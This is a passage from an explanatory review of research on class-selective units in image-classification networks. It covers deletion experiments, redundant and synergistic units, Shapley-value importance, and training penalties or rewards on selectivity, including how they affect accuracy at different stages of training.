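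*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* looked for this kind of backup in a real network by deleting pairs of units from the first hidden layer. The network was a very small MNIST classifier with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units and an accuracy of 94.6%. Deleting single units had very uneven effects, and four of the 20 hardly mattered. Removing unit 12 lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points and left the network unable to recognize most 1s, 4s, 7s and 9s. Removing unit 19 lowered it by 11.6 points, mostly through errors on the digit 1, so the unit that was easier to interpret mattered less overall.

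Deleting two units together sometimes reduced accuracy by more than the sum of the two separate losses. The excess was largest for units 4 and 16. The network still classified many of the 6s correctly after losing either unit 12 or unit 19, but not after losing both. Gains from deleting two units could also exceed the sum of the separate gains. Deleting unit 5 improved accuracy on the digit 5 by 3.14 points and deleting unit 10 improved it by 0.45, but deleting both improved it by 5.16.

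The researchers interpret the extra losses as redundancy, meaning that both units represent the same features. That is plausible, but units that represent different features could produce the same result. One unit might respond to the loop of a 6 and another to its curved stem, and either might be enough for the network to score "6" above the other digits. The network would then fail only when it lost both units, even though they represent different features.

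Larger layers appear to be much more redundant. Amjad and colleagues had to delete about 250 of the highest-scoring units in the fourth hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 networks to destroy the networks' ability to classify, yet 100 of those units were enough for full accuracy. They also suspect redundancy in the second layer of their smaller networks, where deletions did little harm although the units were active and informative. But Hayne and colleagues found that a unit can be informative without later layers using its information.

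Retraining also tests how replaceable units are. In the VGG-19 experiments, the researchers removed a quarter of the filters from one of the two most sensitive layers, then retrained the network. After one pass through the training images, top-five accuracy was within one percentage point of the original. They repeated this cycle until about 80% of the layer's filters were gone, and accuracy still recovered to within four points of the original. The remaining filters could therefore compensate for the removed ones, but they may have done so by learning new features during retraining rather than by using information they already held.

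One way around redundancy is to delete all the units with similar preferences at once, as Prince and colleagues did with face units. They found that classes that activated the face units more strongly lost more accuracy. The correlation between activation and change in accuracy was about as strong when they silenced only the face units in one late layer (−0.60) or only the most selective 1% of units in each layer (−0.54). When they silenced only the face units in the first five layers, the sixth layer's response to faces fell sharply compared with its response to other categories, so the later face units depended on the earlier ones.

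### Units that are informative only together

The opposite can also happen, with units that carry no class information on their own but are indispensable. Amjad and colleagues use the exclusive-or function, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. For a visual version, suppose that each half of a picture is either light or dark, with all four combinations equally common. The network must decide whether the halves match ("uniform") or differ ("split"). Unit 1 outputs 1 if the left half is dark, and unit 2 outputs 1 if the right half is dark. The next layer computes

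ReLU(*t*₁ − *t*₂) + ReLU(*t*₂ − *t*₁)

where *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the two outputs. The result is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

| Left half | Right half | Correct class | Answer with both units | Answer without unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Light | Uniform | Uniform | Uniform |
| Light | Dark | Split | Split | Split |
| Dark | Light | Split | Split | Uniform |
| Dark | Dark | Uniform | Uniform | Split |

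Each unit is on for half of the uniform pictures and half of the split ones, so its selectivity index and its mutual information with the class are both 0. Together, the two outputs determine the class, providing 1 bit of information. Fixing unit 1 at zero makes the network output "split" whenever the right half is dark, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, which is chance level. No measure based on one unit's output at a time can detect unit 1's importance.

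Amjad and colleagues propose a method called partial information decomposition to separate these cases. For two units, it splits their joint information about the class into four parts: what only the first unit provides (*U*₁), what only the second provides (*U*₂), what either provides (*R*, for redundant) and what only the combination provides (*S*, for synergistic). Writing *I* for mutual information and *Y* for the class:

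*I*(*T*₁, *T*₂; *Y*) = *U*₁ + *U*₂ + *R* + *S*

*I*(*T*₁; *Y*) = *U*₁ + *R*

The mutual information of a single unit includes redundant information, which another unit could supply, such as the whole bit in the cat-and-dog example. It leaves out synergistic information, such as the whole bit in the exclusive-or example.

Real networks are unlikely to contain many pure exclusive-or pairs, but milder forms of joint coding are probably common. In the first hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, each unit's response varied a lot from picture to picture but revealed little about the class on its own. Deleting units by rank had much the same effect as deleting them at random. Amjad and colleagues believe that these units are informative mainly in combination, though they did not carry out the decomposition to check.

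A study of orientation selectivity offers more direct evidence that a network can need units with little class selectivity. In *Causal importance of orientation selectivity for generalization in image recognition*, Ukita (2018) deleted filters that prefer edges or stripes at a particular angle. According to Amjad and colleagues, deleting these filters from early layers reduced accuracy more than deleting unselective filters did, while deleting filters from deeper layers had little overall effect.

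These early filters probably have low class selectivity, since pictures of nearly every class contain edges at most angles. This might also help explain why Morcos and colleagues found a negative relationship in early layers. An early unit that strongly prefers one class may detect a feature that is useful for few other classes, unlike the features from its less selective neighbours, which are useful for all classes. None of these experiments tested that explanation.

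### Other ways to predict a unit's importance

If class selectivity is a poor guide to which units matter most overall, the simplest alternative to try is the size of a filter's weights. Of the properties that Zhou and colleagues compared in AlexNet, only the sum of the absolute weights correlated with larger drops in overall accuracy. But it was a weak predictor in the networks that Safaai and colleagues studied.

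The size of a filter's weights also has no fixed meaning. If batch normalization follows the filter, doubling all of its weights changes practically nothing, because the normalization scales the result back down. Weight size can therefore predict importance only to the extent that training gives important filters larger weights. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* measured the effect of training more directly, by how far the distribution of a unit's incoming weights had moved from its random starting point. Across the 400 first-layer units of 20 small networks, those whose distributions had moved further tended to be more important.

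Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, instead measured importance through deletions, but in a way that takes account of other units. Their method borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings fairly among the players. Imagine switching on a network's filters one by one in random order and recording how much each filter improves accuracy when it joins. A filter's Shapley value is its average improvement over all possible orders:

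φᵢ = average of [*V*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *V*(*S*)]

Here *S* is the set of filters that came before filter *i*, and *V* is the accuracy of the network with only the listed filters working. Filters that never change the accuracy get a value of zero, interchangeable filters get equal values, and the values add up to the total accuracy that the filters contribute.

The two imaginary networks show what this adds to deleting units one at a time. With the duplicate units, the first one added raises accuracy from 50% to 100% and the second adds nothing. With the exclusive-or units, accuracy rises from 50% to 100% only when the second is added. Each unit comes first half the time, so each of the four raises accuracy by 25 percentage points on average.

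| Pair of units | Index of each | Loss from deleting one | Loss from deleting both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 1 | 0 points | 50 points | 25 points |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 50 points | 50 points | 25 points |

The Shapley value credits useful units that selectivity misses and others that single deletions miss. But it gives both pairs the same score, so it can't show which units are safe to delete on their own.

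Calculating the values exactly would mean testing every possible set of filters, so Ghorbani and Zou estimated them by removing filters in random orders. To save time, they stopped each removal sequence once the network had practically failed, and concentrated on filters that might belong among the top 100. They applied the method to Inception-v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, which has 17,216 filters in the layers they considered. Deleting the ten filters with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%. Deleting the top 20 lowered it to 8%, while deleting 20 random filters made no difference. Deleting the top 30, fewer than 0.2% of the total, reduced accuracy to chance.

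The collapse does not seem to be a side effect of the method. Ghorbani and Zou describe it as "zeroing out" filters, but they fixed each filter at its average output, so they did not remove a constant signal that later layers depend on. They also chose the filters on one half of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and measured the damage on the other, so lucky selections would not inflate the result.

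The comparison with random filters is less informative than it looks. Many of the 100 most important filters were in early layers, and the first two convolutional layers of Inception-v3 have only 32 filters each, so twenty filters drawn at random from all 17,216 would usually include none from those two layers. Random filters from the same layers as the important ones would have been a fairer control. A comparison with neuron conductance, an earlier method that estimates importance from gradients, is more convincing because it took about twice as many filters chosen by conductance to produce a similar collapse.

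Ghorbani and Zou did not calculate class selectivity, but the most important filters they illustrate are mostly not class detectors. Those in early layers responded to black or white and to vertical stripes or smooth surfaces, and those in later layers to properties such as how crowded or colourful a picture was. To find filters that matter for one class, they recalculated each filter's Shapley value using accuracy on that class alone and excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. Deleting the top 20 remaining filters for carousels reduced accuracy on carousels to 8% but left overall accuracy intact. These class-specific filters were more common in deeper layers, and one of the most important for zebras responded to diagonal stripes. For the four classes they show, deleting filters chosen by Shapley value did more damage than deleting those chosen by weight size,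 response strength or the effect of deleting each filter alone.

Changing weights together can also have a different effect from changing them one at a time. In July 2026, *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* reported that adding the same small amount to the largest 10% of weights at once in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by 45 percentage points, compared with 6 for a random 10%. Yet most of those large weights were not among the most damaging to delete individually. Large weights may therefore matter mainly as a group. But the researchers caution that deleting one weight from a large network changes accuracy by little more than noise, which makes the ranking of individual weights in their ResNets unreliable. Some of the mismatch may therefore be measurement error.

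## Training networks to have less or more selectivity

Deleting units from a trained network cannot show whether the network had to learn them. Selective units might be essential during training but unnecessary afterwards, in which case deleting them would do no harm.

Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed selectivity directly during training, while keeping the architecture, the data and the other training settings the same. Earlier researchers had altered selectivity only indirectly, through batch normalization or dropout, which also change many other things about a network.

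### A penalty or reward in the loss

The added term is called a selectivity regularizer, and the full loss is

loss = −Σ *y*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ) − α*μ*

The sum is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. *p*ᵢ is the probability the network gives to class *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so only the probability of the correct class affects the sum. In the new term, *μ* is the mean selectivity index of the hidden units and α is a number the researcher sets before training. A negative α penalizes selectivity, a positive α rewards it, and an α of 0 gives ordinary training.

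If α is −1 and the mean selectivity index falls from 0.35 to 0.22, the loss drops by 0.13. Raising the network's probability for the correct class from 50% to about 57% on every image would lower the loss by the same amount. With an α of −0.1, the same fall in selectivity lowers the loss by only 0.013.

To calculate *μ*, Leavitt and Morcos average the index over the units of each layer and then average the layers:

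*μ* = (1/*L*) Σ over layers [ (1/*U*) Σ over units (index) ]

*L* is the number of layers and *U* is the number of units in a layer. Suppose an early layer has 64 units with a mean selectivity index of 0.1 and a late layer has 512 units with a mean of 0.5. Pooling all the units would give a mean of 0.46, which the late layer almost entirely determines, whereas averaging the two layer means gives 0.3. The regularizer leaves out the output layer, whose units have to be class-selective.

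The index suits this purpose because it changes smoothly as the weights change, so training can use its gradient. Precision, which counts the classes among a unit's top images, does not change smoothly. During training, the index is calculated on the current batch of images. The values reported below are calculated on the whole test set and averaged over 20 networks with different random seeds for each value of α, or five for ResNet50.

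### Less selectivity did little harm

| Network and data | Mean index, ordinary training | Mean index with penalty | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 points |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.01 | about −2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.07 | −0.5 points |
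| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | about −1 point |

On Tiny ImageNet, ResNet18's accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60% at an α of −1. The gain gradually shrank as the penalty on selectivity increased. At an α of −3, accuracy was back at its ordinary level, with a third of the ordinary selectivity, and it got increasingly worse once the mean selectivity index fell below 0.10. ResNet50 gained about one point on the same dataset.

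Neither CIFAR-10 network improved. ResNet20's drop in accuracy became statistically detectable when its mean selectivity index fell to 0.07, less than a third of its usual value. The network failed badly only under extreme penalties, with an index of about 0.003. VGG16 showed a small but significant drop in accuracy even with the weakest penalty.

The effect also depended on which layers were penalized. Penalizing only the first three layers still improved ResNet18 and made little or no difference to ResNet20. Penalizing only the last three made ResNet20 worse and improved ResNet18 by less than half a point, a gain that disappeared with slightly stronger penalties. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity is less necessary, or more harmful, in early layers than in late ones. This fits the 2018 deletion experiments, where the negative relationship between selectivity and importance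 came mainly from the early layers.

A network can classify with such unselective units because small differences add up across them. At an index of 0.03, a unit responds only about 6% more strongly to its top class than to the rest. Suppose 400 units each average 1.03 for dogs and 0.97 for cats, with a standard deviation of 0.3 within each class. A single unit distinguishes the classes poorly, because the gap between their means is only a fifth of the standard deviation. If the units vary independently, averaging all 400 divides the standard deviation by 20. The gap is then four times the standard deviation, and a cut-off halfway between the two means classifies correctly about 98% of the time.

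Leavitt and Morcos suggest that unselective units might also help if the correlations between them differ from class to class, because the units' joint responses would then carry information about the class. The exclusive-or pair is an extreme example of this.

### More selectivity did harm at once

Every positive α tested lowered ResNet18's accuracy, including the smallest, 0.1. At an α of 5, accuracy was down to about 25%. ResNet20 had lost 5 points by an α of 0.7, and VGG16 and ResNet50 also got worse. ResNet18 was 6 points more accurate when selectivity was penalized with an α of −2 than when it was rewarded with an α of 2. The researchers describe ordinary networks as having about as much selectivity as they can have before performance suffers.

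The collapse under strong rewards happens partly because the early layers have fewer feature maps than the dataset has classes. ResNet18's early layers have 64 maps, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes. If every map at the end of an early block responded to exactly one class, at least 136 classes would produce no response there, and the rest of the network could not tell them apart. This shortage of maps cannot explain the damage from an α of 0.1, when most units still responded to many classes.

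The reward might also have done harm through side effects unrelated to selectivity, such as dead units, which became more common in ResNet20 as α rose and leave a network with less capacity. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos replaced ReLU with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative totals by a fixed fraction instead of turning them into zero, so that a unit never stops learning. The dead units disappeared, but accuracy still collapsed. In ResNet18, dead units never exceeded 3% and appeared only when α was 30 or more, far above the values at which accuracy had already fallen.

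Units might also have reached a high selectivity index by responding weakly to a few images and ignoring the rest. In ResNet18, sparse units, which ignore at least half of the images, made up more than 10% of the total only when α was 10 or higher. Accuracy had already dropped by more than 4 points at much lower values of α. In ResNet20, sparse units became more common, but at an α of 0.7 most units still responded to over 80% of images. This check may be lenient, though. If a feature map counts as responding whenever its average is above zero, a map that is active at only one position would count.

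Practically every unit changed its preferred class at least once during training, so the reward did not lock units into the classes they happened to prefer at the start. In ResNet18, units changed preferred class about as often as normal at an α of 0.1 or 0.2, even though accuracy had already dropped at those values. Phasing in the reward over the first five epochs (passes through the training images) reduced the damage only slightly.

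### Selectivity hidden in combinations of units

A network penalized for selectivity in single units could keep its class selectivity by spreading it over several units. Suppose one unit outputs 1 for dogs and 0 for cats, and another does the reverse, so both have an index of 1. The network could instead learn one unit that outputs their sum, which is 1 for both animals, and another that outputs their difference plus 2, which is 3 for dogs and 1 for cats. The indices are now 0 and 0.5, but the next layer can recover the original two responses with weighted sums.

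Leavitt and Morcos tested for this with canonical correlation analysis. This method takes the activations of two layers on the same images and finds a weighted sum of units in each layer such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs in the same way. It gives a distance between the layers, which is 0 if one layer is just a rotated, stretched or shifted version of the other, so hiding selectivity in this way should not increase the distance.

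Two networks trained with the same settings still differ because they start from different random weights, so the researchers needed a baseline. For each penalty, they compared the 190 distances between pairs of the 20 penalized networks with the 400 distances between a penalized network and an unpenalized one. If the penalty only rotated the activations, the two sets of distances should be similar. The distances to unpenalized networks were larger at every penalty tested in ResNet20 and at every penalty except the weakest in ResNet18, and the difference grew with penalty strength. The penalized networks had therefore learned something other than a rotated copy of the usual solution, although the larger distances don't show that class selectivity is what changed.

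As a second control, the researchers looked directly for hidden selectivity by searching each layer for a new set of directions with the highest possible mean index. They required as many directions as there were units, all at right angles to one another, so that the search could not pick the single most selective direction repeatedly. Values along a direction can be negative, which the index does not allow, so they first subtracted each direction's lowest value. They found the directions using validation images and measured the index on test images.

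The best directions were always more selective than single units, as expected, because the search chose them for their selectivity. But their selectivity also fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had reduced selectivity in combinations of units as well as in single units.

Leavitt and Morcos call this measure an upper bound on the selectivity that a weighted combination could recover, but in practice the search may stop before it finds the best set. The measure also averages over all the directions in a layer, so a network could keep a few highly selective directions among hundreds of unselective ones and still have a low score.

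In the last two convolutional layers, however, the recoverable selectivity hardly changed, whatever the penalty. The researchers suggest that closeness to the output protected it, which is plausible given how these ResNets classify images. Each class score is a weighted sum of the averaged feature maps of the last convolutional layer, and an accurate network has to give most dogs a higher dog score than it gives most other things. The weights for "dog" therefore define a direction that is selective for dogs, even if no single unit is.

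### A constant response also lowers the index

A simpler way to satisfy the penalty is to add the same amount to a unit's response to every image. Suppose a unit's mean response is 3 for its top class and 1 for the others, which gives an index of 0.5. Adding 4 to every response raises the means to 7 and 5 and lowers the index to 2/12, or 0.17. Adding 96 instead lowers it to 0.01. The differences between the unit's responses to different images stay the same, so the unit loses no information about the class.

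These networks could do this with little effect on their output. All of them use batch normalization, which includes an adjustable constant for each feature map, so training can raise a map's response to every image. The batch normalization in the next layer then subtracts the average, which cancels nearly all of the increase. If the penalty worked mainly in this way, the results would be weak evidence about whether networks need selective units.

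The constants that batch normalization adds could still explain the larger distances. Canonical correlation analysis ignores constants added to the final activations, but batch normalization adds its constant before ReLU. Suppose a unit's totals are 3 for dogs, −1 for cats and −3 for planes. ReLU turns these into 3, 0 and 0. If batch normalization first adds 4, ReLU gives 7, 3 and 1 instead. No stretching or shifting turns the first set of responses into the second, so the analysis could register a change, even though the unit has lost no information and now also distinguishes cats from planes.

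The search for selective directions is a better test, because subtracting the lowest value removes any constant. If the shifted unit's lowest response is 4, subtraction brings its means back from 7 and 5 to 3 and 1, and its index back to 0.5. The recoverable selectivity still fell in most layers, so constants are unlikely to explain the whole effect. However, a single image can make the correction fail. If the shifted unit's response to one image were 0, subtraction would change nothing and the index would stay at 0.17.

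Leavitt and Morcos got firmer evidence from two other measures: a unit's precision, which depends only on which images excite it most, and the mutual information between its response and the class. Adding a constant to the response changes neither measure. Both fell along with the index in ResNet18 and ResNet20, so single units did lose class information.

The researchers also repeated the training with d-prime in place of the index:

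*d*′ = (*a* − *b*) / √[ (*s*ₐ² + *s*ₒ²) / 2 ]

The means *a* and *b* are the same as in the index, and *s*ₐ and *s*ₒ are their standard deviations. Adding a constant to a unit's responses cannot lower d-prime, because the constant cancels out of the numerator and doesn't affect the denominator. Penalizing d-prime had only modest effects on accuracy, though the improvement in ResNet18 disappeared, while rewarding it quickly reduced accuracy severely. Networks can therefore keep most of their accuracy with units that separate the classes less well, even when adding a constant doesn't help.

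These tests are consistent with the main claim that networks learn more unit selectivity than they need, but they make the size of the excess uncertain. An unknown part of the fall in the selectivity index from 0.35 to 0.12 in ResNet18, or of the twentyfold fall in ResNet20, may come from constant responses. An easy way to estimate this part roughly would be to subtract each unit's lowest response, without changing the directions, and recalculate the index for the penalized networks.

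Adding a constant before ReLU lowers the selectivity index without losing information. Subtracting a constant can raise the index, but it pushes weak responses below zero, and ReLU then sets them all to zero. Some of the difference between penalizing and rewarding selectivity may therefore come from how the index is defined, but not all of it, because the same imbalance appeared with d-prime.

Sampling noise also makes the lowest values hard to interpret. The index uses the highest class mean, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes with 50 test images each, so one mean will be fairly high by chance. If a unit has no class preference and the standard deviation of its responses is half their mean, the highest of its 200 class means will typically be about 19% above average, giving an index of about 0.09. The level at which ResNet18's performance began to drop, 0.10, might therefore be close to no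 selectivity at all. To go much lower, a network has to make its units' responses vary less from image to image, relative to their mean, and that could harm performance for reasons unrelated to class. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes with 1,000 test images each, the same calculation gives an index of only about 0.01.

### How much weight the accuracy gain can bear

ResNet18's gain of 2 points means that it classified about 200 more of the 10,000 test images correctly. The uncertainty in each average was below 0.2 points, so the gain is not due to chance variation between networks. It also does not depend on picking the best α after the fact, because all the penalties between −0.1 and −2.5 improved accuracy.

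The gain was over a low baseline, however, as the ordinary ResNet18 got almost half of the test images wrong. Leavitt and Morcos had set aside 50 training images per class for validation, which left 450 for each of the 200 classes. They trained ResNet18 for 90 epochs with batches of 4,096 images, or only about 2,000 weight updates. ResNet20, which showed no gain, was trained for about 35,000 updates. A network trained as briefly as ResNet18 on so few images per class might benefit from many kinds of regularization, so part of the gain could come from regularization in general rather than from the change in selectivity. Comparing the selectivity penalty with other regularizers, tuned equally carefully, would help separate the two effects.

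The datasets are also small by the standards of image classification, with downsized photographs and at most 200 classes. Leavitt and Morcos warn that their results cover only convolutional networks for image classification and might reflect quirks of the benchmark datasets.

A later test on the full ImageNet did not reproduce the gain. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) applied nearly the same regularizer to the early and intermediate layers of ResNet-50. Penalizing selectivity from the beginning of training made networks significantly less accurate than ordinary ones, but starting the penalty after five epochs made no substantial difference. The two studies are hard to compare exactly because they differ in the network, the layers penalized and the number of classes. Still, the evidence that less selectivity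 improves accuracy comes from only two networks and one small dataset. The claim that networks can do without much of their selectivity has broader support, though on ImageNet it depends on when the penalty begins.

In *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos also used the regularizer to study how well networks classify altered images.

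### Methods that reward class-specific filters

Other researchers have trained networks to have more class-specific units, hoping to make the networks easier to understand. The effect on accuracy depends on the method, although Leavitt and Morcos's results suggest that accuracy should fall.

Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, worked only on the last convolutional layer. Their method learns a table of gates, numbers between 0 and 1, with one gate for every combination of filter and class. In some epochs, the network has to classify each training image after its filters' outputs have been multiplied by the gates for the image's true class. A filter with a gate of 0 for dogs then contributes nothing when the picture shows a dog. The full objective is

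loss = CE(ordinary) + λ₁ CE(gated) + λ₂ × (penalty on the sum of the gates)

CE stands for cross-entropy, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the added terms. The penalty applies only when the sum exceeds a chosen limit, and it pushes most gates towards 0. The method keeps each filter's largest gate at 1 to avoid switching any filter off. Similar classes can share a filter. The method doesn't use the gates during testing, when the true class is unknown.

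| Network and data | Classes | Filters in the layer | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, gated training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 64 | 91.69% | 91.92% |
| ResNet152, animals from PASCAL VOC | 6 | 2,048 | 84.47% | 85.18% |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1,000 | 512 | 69.76% | 67.84% |

The filters became more specific with gated training. On CIFAR-10, the average mutual information between a filter and the class it is most informative about rose from 0.11 to 0.16. Gated training also improved accuracy slightly on the two small datasets, by 23 of 10,000 images on CIFAR-10 and about 12 of 1,700 on PASCAL VOC, but lowered it by 1.9 points on ImageNet, by far the largest test. Liang and colleagues' conclusion that accuracy was not sacrificed therefore holds only for the small datasets. The two PASCAL networks also had different numbers of layers frozen during training, so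 the gates were not the only difference between them.

A shortage of filters may explain the loss. CIFAR-10 networks have about six filters per class, but ImageNet networks have about two classes per filter, so if each filter specialized in a single class, many classes would have none. Another line of work met the same limit. *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) introduced a loss function that pushes each filter in the upper layers to respond to one part of an object, such as an animal's head, without needing part labels. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019) divides a layer's filters among the categories. The researchers concede that with many categories, each gets only a few filters, which lowers accuracy slightly.

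Even so, a loss of 0 to 2 points of accuracy is small compared with the collapse in Leavitt and Morcos's experiments. The choice of layer cannot fully explain the difference, because rewarding the selectivity index in only the last three layers also lowered accuracy immediately in ResNet18 and ResNet20. The difference more likely comes from what each method rewards. A unit can raise its index by dropping its responses to every class but one, whether or not those responses were useful. Gated training rewards filters for specializing only if the network can still classify images with them. The two methods may also have produced different amounts of selectivity, but Liang and colleagues did not measure the index.

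On CIFAR-10, the gated network could no longer recognize planes after losing the filters that the gates had assigned to planes. The ordinary network still recognized planes after losing the 10% of its filters that responded most strongly to them. This suggests that a network trained to specialize depends on its specialized filters. Ordinary training reached nearly the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, however, so the task does not require this degree of specialization.

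## When in training selective units matter

A network can lose much of its class selectivity and keep its accuracy, yet ordinary training always produces selective units. Ranadive and colleagues asked why networks learn selectivity if they hardly need it after training. Earlier researchers had either deleted units after training or penalized selectivity throughout training, so they could not tell whether selective units were useful for a while and then stopped mattering.

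The 2023 study trained ten copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs and measured the selectivity index after every epoch. ResNet-50 has an initial convolutional stage followed by four groups of blocks, which the study calls modules 4 to 7. Modules 4 to 6 are the early and middle part of the network, and module 7 is next to the output. The units studied are the feature maps that each block outputs. Each block outputs 256 of them in module 4, 512 in module 5, 1,024 in module 6 and 2,048 in module 7.

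### A burst of selectivity in the first epoch

Selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch. In modules 4, 5 and 6 it then fell over the next few epochs and slowly settled, while in module 7 it stayed high. The researchers had thought it would probably behave like accuracy, rising quickly and then levelling off. When they saved the network every 1,000 batches, they found that the rise came after about 2,000 batches of 128 images, a fifth of the way through the first epoch.

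The index settled at about 0.7 in module 7, 0.4 in module 6, and 0.2 to 0.3 in modules 4 and 5. With 1,000 classes, a unit can have a fairly high index without preferring a single class. For example, a unit that fired equally for ImageNet's roughly 400 animal classes and for nothing else would score 0.43. Much of the early burst could therefore come from units that make broad distinctions, such as animals versus objects, which would be natural for a network to learn first.

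Ranadive and colleagues describe the selective units in the early and middle layers of a trained network as a vestige of this burst. Their results for two smaller networks, ResNet18 and ResNet34, count against that, at least for modules 4 and 5. Only modules 6 and 7 had a burst in those networks, yet modules 4 and 5 ended up about as selective as in ResNet-50, so their selectivity can't be left over from a burst. Some of it may be sampling noise, as on Tiny ImageNet, since the validation set has only 50 images per class.

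### Deleting selective units at different epochs

To find out when the network relies on its selective units, the researchers took copies of it from different epochs and deleted the units of one module cumulatively, either in random order or starting with the most selective. They rescaled the accuracies to compare weak networks from early epochs with strong ones from late epochs, and summarized each accuracy curve by the area under it.

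Deleting the most selective units first did more damage in early epochs than in later ones, while random deletion did about the same relative damage at every epoch. The effect was strongest in module 6 and visible in module 4, but it was less clear in module 5, and the researchers do not explain why.

Even in the early epochs, random deletion did more damage than selective deletion in all three of these modules. Selective units mattered more then than they did later, but still less than a typical unit. The early effect might not reflect any special role for selectivity. If most units in a module are selective during the burst, the ones deleted first differ less from the rest, so deleting them should do damage closer to that of random deletion.

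In module 7, deleting the most selective units first was the more damaging order throughout training. One would expect this so close to the output, but Morcos and colleagues found no relationship between selectivity and damage in the later layers of their networks. They deleted units one at a time, and redundancy between units can mask the damage from a single deletion.

### Penalizing selectivity from different starting points

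Ranadive and colleagues switched Leavitt and Morcos's selectivity regularizer on or off at different epochs to find out what the network needed to learn. They applied the regularizer only to modules 4 to 6.

Their main experiments set α to −20, a very strong penalty. Lowering the average index by 0.1 reduces the loss by 2. For comparison, a network guessing among 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy of about 6.9.

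| When the penalty applied (α = −20) | Accuracy compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| From the start onward | Significantly lower, with no recovery by epoch 60 |
| First four epochs only | Lower at first, recovered by about epoch 20 |
| From epoch 5 onward | Almost the same |

The researchers plot the accuracies without giving numbers, so the results show how the networks rank but not how many percentage points of accuracy were lost. The network penalized from the start lost accuracy on the training images as well as the validation images, which means that it had trouble learning its training set, not only generalizing from it.

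Starting the penalty after one to four epochs was about as harmless as starting it after five, which narrows the sensitive period to the first epoch. After one epoch, selectivity in the early and middle modules is still well above its final level, so suppressing the rest of the burst apparently does no harm.

Weaker penalties did less damage. At an α of −1, it made little difference whether the penalty began immediately, began at epoch 5 or was absent. At −5, starting immediately was worse than waiting, and at −10 the gap was significant. Because these comparisons ended at epoch 20, the early penalty may only have slowed learning at −5 and −10. Leavitt and Morcos had seen such a delay in ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, where the network normally took 35 epochs to reach 95% of its best test accuracy but took up to 51 with some values of α between −2 and 1.

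Ranadive and colleagues call the early phase critical, but the network whose burst of selectivity was suppressed for four epochs caught up once the penalty ended. Disruption during other critical periods does permanent damage. *Epoch wise critical periods and singular learning theory* describes an experiment in which Achille and colleagues trained classifiers on blurred CIFAR-10 pictures before switching to sharp ones. If the switch came too late, the networks ended up with a poor solution.

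In the selectivity experiments, lasting harm occurred only when a network both missed the burst and had low selectivity later. The network may need to form selective units at the very beginning, or it may just need some period of training without the penalty, early or late. Penalizing selectivity for the first few epochs, pausing for one epoch and then resuming would distinguish these possibilities, but the researchers did not try it.

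It is also unclear whether the harm is specific to selectivity. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) lists several other important changes in the earliest iterations, so a strong penalty on almost any property might disrupt a network then. An equally strong penalty on an unrelated property would have been a useful control.

It is also unclear what the harmless late penalty shows, because adding a constant to a unit's responses lowers the index without removing class information. Unlike Leavitt and Morcos, the researchers tracked only the index, so units in the network penalized from epoch 5 may have kept more class information than you would expect from their low index.

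### Rewarding selectivity early

Even if some selectivity early in training helps, rewarding more of it hurt the network in every setting the researchers tried. They first rewarded selectivity in modules 4 to 6 for the first four epochs, with an α of 10 or 20. This pushed the selectivity index close to 1 and made the network much worse. They then tried α values of 1 and 5 on all four modules, for either the first four epochs or only one, and accuracy still fell.

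They conclude that an ordinary network learns roughly the right amount of selectivity. They may be right, but their smallest reward was ten times the smallest that Leavitt and Morcos had tested, so a slight increase in selectivity on ImageNet remains untested. The smallest rewards did lower accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, so a benefit seems unlikely.

Both penalizing and rewarding selectivity made the network's early predictions less balanced across classes. In each epoch, the researchers counted how often the network predicted each class and averaged the counts for the five most common predictions. Both the penalty and the reward raised this average, although the researchers had expected the penalty to lower it. The imbalance disappeared after the first few epochs. They suspect that a network without selective units has difficulty learning at first and defaults to predicting a few classes. If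 so, the imbalance could be a result of slow learning rather than its cause.

### The shortcut account

Ranadive and colleagues propose that selective units form so early, and in layers so far from the output, because the network is almost linear at first. In a linear network, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, so many layers can compute nothing that a single layer could not. All the layers would then learn the same crude class distinctions together, and the later layers would use those already present in the early ones. Ranadive and colleagues call these distinctions shortcut solutions.

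Skip connections could make this easy, because each block only adds a correction to its input. For example, if a unit responds at 5 to dogs and 1 to everything else, and the next block's correction is never larger than 0.1, the matching unit in that block will also respond at about 5 and 1. It will be about as selective, even though the block has added almost nothing. As training continues and the corrections grow, the early layers can develop features that are useful for many classes, while module 7 distinguishes between the classes.

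The evidence for this account comes from centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similar two layers' responses are. It compares which pairs of images produce similar activations in each layer. In its common linear form, the score is

CKA = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

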